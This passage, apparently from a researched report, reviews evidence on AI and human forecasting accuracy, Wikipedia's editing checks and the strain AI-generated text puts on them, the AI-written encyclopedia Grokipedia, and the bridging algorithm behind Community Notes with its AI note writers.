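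| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists came closer, but they also thought the Olympiad result was very unlikely. Across all the settled questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

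Among the participants, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. A good record so far therefore gives little guidance about whose estimate for 2100 to trust, and it doesn't show that the worried side was right about extinction as well.

FRI now surveys specialists, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. One event can't show that 60% was too low, but few panelists probably expected a solution within a year.

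FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar surprise in the survey of April and May 2026. The survey used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

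Panellists have slightly raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040, which they rate on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI system on sale that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

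Crowds don't always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a crowd forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. That forecast covered only one year, whereas the tournament's participants had to predict developments beyond the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after they finished.

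### AI forecasters against the best human crowds

AI systems also make forecasts. A typical forecasting "bot" uses a language model to search the news, work out how often similar events have happened, and produce several probabilities, which it then averages. Metaculus compares a team of the top ten bots with a team of its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores, with negative numbers meaning that the bots did worse.

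| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

By the summer of 2026 the two teams were effectively level, though four of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. Bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first that an AI had won. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that the bot took less than 150 hours and about $2,000 to build. According to the same article, the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions span only four months.

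FRI runs another comparison, ForecastBench, which mixes questions generated from data series with questions from forecasting platforms and markets. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human scores dated from 2024, so FRI estimated how the same people would have done on newer questions. It warned that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

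Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, objected strongly. In *Not So Fast*, it complained that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, which denied them the advantages of a team. It also asked whether the AI systems were forecasting or just copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found some support for this worry. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, so the finding doesn't show that people forecast better than AI.

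The Metaculus results are harder to dismiss because people and bots forecast the same new questions in the same season. Together with the cup results, they make it likely that the best AI systems now match the best human crowds on questions that resolve within a few months. AI forecasts are also much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

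It is less clear whether people with AI help forecast better than either people or AI alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%. This is good evidence that AI helps people, but it doesn't show that people improve on AI. According to the review, Pros already use language models in their work, so the summer's tie may have been between people with AI help and AI alone. That would suggest people add little on short-run questions, though four Pros topped the rankings, so the most skilled people may still add something.

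Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still gives an edge in forecasts that look years ahead. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

### From a forecast to a decision

Forecasting companies already have clients in government and business. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector. Mantic's co-founder says customers use its forecasts when they trade. These accounts show demand for forecasts, but they don't include an example of a forecast changing a decision about AI, or show what the client would have done without it.

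A decision may not depend on a precise probability. One sceptic in FRI's follow-up project thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policy, since both were far too high. Someone who agrees would favour the same policy even after months spent narrowing the gap between the two figures.

Decision makers usually want conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they act. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If governments would pause AI development only after a frightening accident, forecasters might correctly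 give a higher chance of disaster in a world with a pause than in one without, even though the pause itself made disaster less likely.

### Questions that scoring cannot reach

Forecasts of very rare events are hard to score, and extinction is the hardest case. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if everyone died, and, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, survival to 2100 would be little evidence on whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone.

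As a partial substitute, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, but they may simply have understood the group better. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, people in a public survey connected with the tournament put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when they gave odds rather than percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, though it was probably smaller among tournament participants.

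A question that can be settled may still not measure what it was meant to. An early survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. FRI first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. But if a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, the most likely share choosing "rapid" is 0%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably misread the question as well. FRI corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stood. The 2026 question on AGI also depends on what most panellists will agree to, so the date of 2050 is partly a forecast of opinion.

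Many questions that matter for AI safety would interest only a few specialists. Public platforms mostly carry questions of general interest, and when few people forecast a question, a single careless forecast or modest bet can move the result a long way. AI systems can supply more forecasts cheaply, but adding more of them doesn't guarantee a better answer. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the Pros, while the ten best bots almost matched them.

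The people who know most about AI companies are often employees with confidential information. An engineer who knows that a laboratory will delay a new model because it failed a safety test could bet against an on-time release and make the market price more accurate. But the profit comes from other traders, who may leave if they keep losing to insiders. An employee with money at stake also has a reason to hide the failed test from colleagues until the bet is placed, or even to cause a delay. Polls without bets remove most of that temptation, but they also remove most of the engineer's reason to reveal anything.

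## Wikipedia and Wikidata: accuracy, influence and the strain of AI text

Wikipedia articles may contain only what published sources have already reported, so an engineer who knew that a laboratory's model had failed a safety test could not reveal it there. Editors summarise those sources and argue over the summary, so their collective judgement is mostly about which sources to trust and how to describe what they contain.

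### From an edit to its acceptance or removal

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes Wikipedia's main sourcing rules. The "verifiability" policy requires that readers be able to trace information to a reliable published source. "No original research" forbids editors from adding their own analysis, including any conclusion that none of their sources draws. According to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), editors also keep a list of 880 web domains whose reliability they have often debated, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Under these rules, editors may have to remove a true statement that has no source, and may keep a false one from a respected newspaper until somebody finds a better source.

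Suppose a reader without an account changes Rome's population from 2.8 million to 28 million. On the English edition, most edits appear immediately, and the checking mainly happens afterwards:

1. Before the site saves the edit, automatic filters look for known patterns of abuse and can block it.
2. Within seconds a bot called ClueBot NG estimates how likely the edit is to be vandalism, and reverses it if the score is high enough.
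3. Volunteer patrollers watch a live list of changes. Other models estimate whether each edit is damaging and whether its writer meant well, so the patrollers can start with the worst.
4. Editors who have put the Rome article on their personal watchlists see the change and can compare it with the cited source.

ClueBot NG's operators set its threshold so that it wrongly reverts about one good edit in 1,000, and they report that it catches about 40% of vandalism at that setting. If 50 of every 1,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would remove 20 of them and wrongly revert about one of the other 950. A lower threshold would catch more vandalism but drive away more well-meaning newcomers. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) studied periods when the bot had stopped working. Damaging edits took almost twice as long to be removed, but people eventually removed them, so the bot mainly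 saves time.

When editors keep undoing one another's work, a rule limits each of them to three reversals per page in 24 hours. Administrators, who are experienced editors with extra powers, can also protect the page. Semi-protection restricts editing to accounts with at least four days of age and ten edits, and full protection restricts it to administrators.

Editors are supposed to settle disagreements on the article's public talk page. If that fails, they can open a "request for comment" inviting the wider community to join in. An uninvolved editor normally closes the discussion by weighing the arguments against Wikipedia's policies, so the side with more votes doesn't automatically win. An elected Arbitration Committee handles the worst conflicts, but it rules on editors' behaviour, not on article content. *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (Im et al., 2018) examined 7,316 requests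 for comment and found that about a third had never reached a formal conclusion.

Wikidata also has patrollers, vandalism models and page protection, and its fixed format lets contributors attach constraints to each property. For example, a place of birth must be a place, and most people should have only one date of birth. If someone enters "Roman Catholic" as a place of birth, the site shows a warning and adds the statement to a list of violations for others to fix. It usually saves the statement anyway, because real facts sometimes break the rules. Constraints catch malformed statements better than false ones. Changing Rome's population from 2,777,979 to 2,177,979 would violate no constraint, so someone would have to open the reference, if there is one, to catch the error.

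### How accurate the articles are

The best-known study of Wikipedia's accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. In 2005 the journal Nature sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica objected that Nature had sent reviewers some abridged or rearranged text and had counted disputed points as errors, but Nature stood by its results.

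Later studies of medical articles show that Wikipedia's measured accuracy depends heavily on the source it is compared with. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. In the same year, Hasty and colleagues checked articles on ten costly medical conditions against peer-reviewed research and reported significant discrepancies in nine. Textbooks and encyclopedia articles both summarise settled knowledge, so they tend to agree. Individual research papers often contradict one another, so a paper that disagrees with Wikipedia doesn't necessarily mean Wikipedia is wrong.

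In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search Wikipedia for conflicting statements and people to confirm them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. When two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. The method misses any error that appears in only one place or that every article repeats.

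Deliberate falsehoods usually disappear quickly, but some can last for years. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied hoax articles that had got past the first patroller. Other editors flagged 90% of them within an hour, while about 1% survived for more than a year. People shown a hoax and a genuine article side by side picked out the hoax only 66% of the time. A program that used additional clues, such as the creator's history and links from other articles, got 86% right.

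### Small languages and contested subjects

These results come mostly from the English and German editions, where many people check each change. Some small editions have almost nobody checking. It emerged in 2020 that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written tens of thousands of pages of the Scots Wikipedia in a kind of misspelt English. On the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators, whose powers were meant to protect it from abuse, kept control for about a decade and used it to promote nationalist versions of history, according to an assessment published in 2021 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

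Automation can also make an edition larger than its community can maintain. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs created over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million Egyptian Arabic articles of disputed quality. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of online text in such languages, so translation software may learn from the errors and produce more of them.

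Even a Wikipedia edition with many active editors can fail on a contested subject if a determined group outlasts everyone else. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) argued that a few editors had skewed English articles on the Holocaust in Poland for years, partly by citing fringe authors. The Arbitration Committee opened a case and barred some editors from the topic, but only after the two historians had published their long paper, and few subjects can expect that kind of scrutiny.

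The largest body of evidence on political slant concerns the United States. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles and found that Wikipedia's leaned further towards the Democrats, but that the gap shrank as an article received more revisions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises later work that found a mild to moderate tendency to write more negatively about right-of-centre figures. This may partly reflect the news sources that Wikipedia's sourcing rules favour.

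Political disagreement among editors may improve articles. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Shi and colleagues estimated editors' politics from how much they contributed to liberal and conservative topics. Articles edited by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives had higher quality than those edited by one-sided or moderate groups. The advantage was largest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. On talk pages, mixed groups had longer debates that stayed closer to the content.

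This fits Bauer and Haret's model of discussion, in which a group goes wrong because the winning side has no reason to publish its evidence. When both sides have committed members, each has a reason to add what the other left out. But the study was observational, and people who dislike arguments may avoid such articles. An algorithm scored article quality, mostly from visible features such as length, headings and number of references. Editors who argue add references to defend themselves, so their articles could score higher without being more accurate.

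### Experiments that changed what experts wrote

Most evidence that experts use Wikipedia is hard to interpret because important discoveries attract both scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Researchers have avoided this problem by writing Wikipedia articles and randomly choosing which to publish.

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, commissioned chemistry graduate students to write articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They posted a randomly chosen half, withheld the rest, and compared the wording of both sets with that of journal papers published over the following months. The wording of the papers moved closer to that of the posted articles, and the researchers estimated the effect at about one word in every 300 in related papers. Papers cited in the new articles also gained academic citations. Chemists seem to have used the articles much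 as they use a review article, to find out what is known and who discovered it.

*Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to Irish law. Law students wrote more than 150 articles about decisions of Ireland's Supreme Court, and the researchers again published a random half. Judges cited a decision over 20% more often if it had an article. The wording of their judgments also showed traces of the articles, which suggests that the judges or their clerks had read the articles and not just learned that the cases existed. The increase came from the High Court, whose judges must follow Supreme Court precedents and have heavy caseloads. The researchers detected no change in citations by the higher courts.

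Together these are the strongest evidence that a crowdsourced knowledge base changes what experts do. The effects are large relative to the effort, since a student can write an article in a few days.

Neither experiment measured whether the science or the rulings got better. Citations would rise whether a busy judge used Wikipedia to find a relevant precedent they might otherwise have missed or relied on a student's summary instead of reading the decision. The increase was greatest for decisions that supported the judge's argument, so some judges may have used the articles to find support for a conclusion they had already reached. To find out whether rulings improved, researchers could ask legal scholars to grade the judgments without knowing which precedents had articles, or check whether appeal courts overturned fewer judgments.

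People with worse motives can also influence decisions through Wikipedia. The students had legal training and no stake in the cases, but a party to a lawsuit could write an article about a helpful precedent and leave out its limits. In AI safety, a clear article about a testing method could lead more laboratories to adopt it, whether or not the method worked.

### What AI text does to the checks

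Language models weaken the main clue that Wikipedia's patrollers use. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit, describes the problem as its technology chief, Sage Ross, sees it. Editors used to judge a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject, and anyone promoting a product had to work to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone. Now anyone can use a chatbot to produce text with these qualities for as many articles as they like.

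Early chatbots invented references, which made their text easier to recognize. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports that Ellia Lebleu, a founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that this had become much rarer. Models can now find real sources, but Lebleu described citations that don't support the text as "extremely commonplace". 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, an article from Taiwan, gives the example of an AI-written passage on the page about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French works that were off the subject, and the French one was about a different organism.

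These errors take far longer to find than to make. If an article has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to check, one volunteer needs two and a half hours to check a text that a model wrote in a minute. Lebleu describes an editor who created five articles, each several thousand words long, within five minutes.

In 2023 the Wikipedia community considered a ban on AI text "too harsh" because AI made some editors more productive, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. Opinion changed as the volume of AI text grew. In 2025 editors let administrators delete certain AI-written articles without the usual discussion. One editor argued in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that a site needs to be able to delete bogus content as fast as people can generate it.

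In March 2026, the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule by a vote of 44 to 2 (40 to 2 according to Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content*). The rule prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had only ruled out generating articles "from scratch", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Editors may still ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing if they review the result and the model adds no content. They may also use one for translation if they know both languages well enough to check it.

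Lebleu has worked with the company Pangram to estimate how much AI text still arrives. Pangram's detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. She thought the new rules could have caused the fall, or that AI text could be getting harder to detect. The March rule can explain only part of a fall in early 2026, but the narrower guideline was already in force. The figures include drafts that reviewers later rejected, so they don't measure how much of what readers see was written by AI. Most of the flagged submissions came from new editors, some of whom may not have known the rule. The proportion was lower among people with training and supervision. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from Wiki Education's programmes, or about 6%.

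The AI detector Pangram seldom mistakes older human writing for AI. Wiki Education ran years of student work through it and got no hits from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. It can still be wrong about an individual today, and people also make false accusations without using a detector. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years describes being falsely accused of adding AI text to an article and failing to get a remedy. Under English Wikipedia's guidance, according to 林, a high detector score alone is not a valid reason for quick deletion, and volunteers are supposed to check the sources and the edit history.

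The sourcing rules also assume that somebody checked the source. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and found that about 9% were partly or fully AI-generated, with a higher share in small local papers. On the wider web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one page in four contained AI text in August 2026. An editor who accurately summarises a local newspaper may therefore repeat a model's mistake, and neither the March rule nor a detector run on the editor's prose would prevent it.

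Scientific publishing faces a similar flood, and in October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

### An encyclopedia that AI writes

Elon Musk's company xAI took the opposite course and in October 2025 launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he described as politically biased. Grokipedia began with about 885,000 articles and had over 6 million by August 2026. Readers can't edit articles directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

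The first version of Grokipedia drew heavily on Wikipedia, which it was meant to replace. Triedman and Mantzarlis, one of whom is a part-time contractor for Wikipedia's commercial arm, collected nearly all of its articles and found that 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some of the others also copied Wikipedia, in one case including a typing error. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok more often rewrote articles with many references and recent disputes, and tended to leave the most popular pages unchanged. The sources changed considerably in the articles it rewrote.

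| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to domains that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to domains they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Citations to academic work | About 27% | About 10% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
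| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Politicians' articles that AI judges rated as biased | 29.7% | 39% | Vlahos and colleagues |

The ratings in the first two rows come from Wikipedia's own editors, so they favour Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with reliability scores that combine outside experts' ratings of news sites. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia didn't cite it at all.

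The studies' findings on academic sources seem to conflict. At launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found far fewer academic citations on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia in 1,000 heavily edited topics in September 2026. They used a later version and classified each cited work instead of its web address. This matters because about 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many of those are scholarly. The categories Mehdizadeh and colleagues used describe the kind of source, not whether it supports the claim.

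Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, tested the accuracy of claims in Grokipedia and in their own AI encyclopedia, which a small OpenAI model wrote from memory. For the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia topics, another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with Wikipedia. It confirmed 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims and judged 1.8% false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for LLMpedia. It could not confirm or refute the rest. A claim that corrected a mistake in Wikipedia would count as false, but the error rates were almost the same when the claims were checked against other trusted websites. These rates may be too high, since in a sample where the model judged 33 claims false, a human checker counted 24 false claims.

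An article can be slanted even if every claim in it is true. Vlahos and colleagues asked four AI models to rate articles on 1,394 politicians from many countries. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. The exact percentages mean little, because Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia's were more favorable to social liberals.

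Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, analyzed biographies of 1,614 American politicians with a program that estimates whether the writer of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. The more conservative a politician's voting record is, the more conservative the biography's writer appears, and this relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. For example, Wikipedia records that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Grokipedia's model may be writing about each politician in the voice of their supporters. However, the program can't distinguish between endorsing a politician's views and describing them at length, so part of the effect could come from fuller description.

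Grokipedia's bigger weakness may be that nobody outside xAI can keep it running. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) report that a sample of over 34,000 pages showed no decisions on suggested edits after late April and 13,002 suggestions waiting in August. One concerned SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June. Archived copies of about 480 pages showed no change to the text after 24 April. The site's log also showed many accepted edits relabelled as rejected after a mass rewrite in March. Wikipedia's volunteers can also fall behind, but its public history lets anyone see the backlog and take over the work.

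### The case for AI-written reference works

The strongest argument for AI-written encyclopedias is coverage. In a random sample of 1,000 subjects from LLMpedia, 433 had no Wikipedia article. LLMpedia's main model generated about a million articles at a reported cost of about $3,500, or roughly a third of a cent each. For a little-known chemical, or a town whose language has few editors, the alternative to an AI article is usually no article. AI can also respond faster to suggested edits. Before the freeze, Grokipedia typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes, and it accepted most factual updates. DiResta and Robertson, despite their criticisms, consider many of its articles thorough and think that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could cover more than Wikipedia does.

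Inaccuracy is a weaker objection to AI-written encyclopedias than it was. A small model wrote LLMpedia with no sources to consult, yet fewer than 1% of its claims on popular topics were demonstrably false. Stronger models with access to sources should do better. But on subjects with no Wikipedia article, other trusted websites confirmed only 58% of LLMpedia's claims and contradicted fewer than 1%. The rest might be true, but readers would have no way to tell, and an AI encyclopedia would be most useful on these subjects.

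Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, still thinks AI is too unreliable to edit articles directly, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026). Editors also object to the loss of accountability. On Wikipedia a reader can see who added a sentence and challenge them, whereas the owner of an AI encyclopedia can change the slant of every article with one instruction. Saeed and Razniewski tested this by telling their models to write as a conservative or as a left-leaning author. On Dutch colonial history, the left-leaning versions used more words such as "plunder" and the conservative versions used more words about development, but factual precision stayed within 3.6 percentage points, so a fact-check would not have detected the difference.

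Lebleu has suggested keeping a human-written core and offering an AI-assisted version alongside it. Wales would let AI agents alert editors to news they might otherwise miss. Semnani and colleagues provide some evidence for this division of labour. When they gave experienced Wikipedia editors their tool for finding contradictions, the editors found about 65% more in the same time, and people still decided which statement was right.

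## Checking contributions without editors: Community Notes and machine-checked mathematics

On Wikipedia, experienced editors decide which of two conflicting statements stays, and readers have to trust their judgement. Two other systems accept contributions from strangers without relying on editors in this way. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, publishes a user's note on a misleading post when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Shared libraries of formal mathematics accept a proof only if a computer program can verify every step.

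### How bridging selects a note

Twitter, as X was then called, started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note. At first the site recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging algorithm that replaced it. The algorithm codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

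r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is an overall mean, and iᵤ is higher for raters who approve of most notes. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. iₙ measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints and general leniency explain. In the 2022 version, the site showed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if iₙ was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

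The algorithm adjusts all the terms together until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings. Users who tend to approve of the same notes therefore get similar viewpoint values, even though the algorithm is given no labels for which users are on the left or right.

Suppose 25 equally lenient people rate two notes. Twenty have a viewpoint of +1, five have a viewpoint of −1, and μ is 0.3.

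| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger side | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller side | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 84% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's own term, iₙ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result under the 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Result under bridging | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the predictions have to average 1 on the larger side and 0.2 on the smaller side, so 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.2, which gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.4. Both sides like note B equally, so viewpoint explains none of its approval and all the credit goes to the note. The real algorithm also penalises large values, and the penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints. It therefore attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to the note. In this example the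 penalties would lower both notes' scores, but note B would still pass.

Mutual-reinforcement scores reward a bloc of voters for agreeing with one another, whereas bridging attributes most of that agreement to a shared viewpoint. An attacker could get around bridging by building up fake accounts on both sides and having them all approve the same note. The 2022 system made this harder by requiring a verified phone number and a record of ratings. It also ignored raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional labels, counting only ratings made before a label appeared so that people couldn't copy the outcome. This and similar filters removed about half the raters.

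### Accuracy, delay and effect on spread

Twitter's researchers tested the notes by showing misleading posts to random samples of users, some with a note and some without. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. The researchers had used the same survey to choose the best of several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect. A new survey in April 2022 found an effect of 26% for bridging but did not compare it with the old rule. The improvement over ordinary voting is therefore probably smaller than the first survey suggests.

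These surveys measured whether people moved away from a post's claim, not whether the note was accurate, so a wrong note that turned people against a correct post would also count as a success. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. Authoritative sources on vaccines are easy to find and link to, so notes on other topics may be less accurate. The paper also cites research that found notes on common falsehoods tend to build on professional fact-checks, so some of the crowd's accuracy may come from specialists.

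Notes also affect what people share. When Twitter randomly decided which users would see notes, those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies that estimated larger effects on a post's overall spread. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that their authors would delete them.

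Most notes arrive too late to prevent the early spread. In the field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), successful notes by human writers took a median of 5.9 hours to reach "helpful" status. If a post gets 70% of its reposts before the note appears, a 46% drop in later reposts reduces the total by only about 14%.

The public never sees most notes. Miller and colleagues found that 10.4% of human-written notes with enough ratings for a verdict reach "helpful" status and 9.0% reach "not helpful", while the rest remain undecided. This is partly deliberate, since Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. Raters are also scarce. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the undecided notes have fewer.

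### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, with only people rating the notes. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. It is the closest thing to a live test of Forethought's idea of extending such notes to the whole internet.

Anyone can connect an AI writer, but the writer has to qualify first. At least 95% of the links in its 50 latest notes must work, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of the notes. Another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Once a writer qualifies, its daily limit depends mostly on its hit rate. This is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number with enough ratings to count. If 14 of a writer's 100 such notes reach "helpful" status and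 4 reach "not helpful", its hit rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20% the limit is 500. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, 32 had submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

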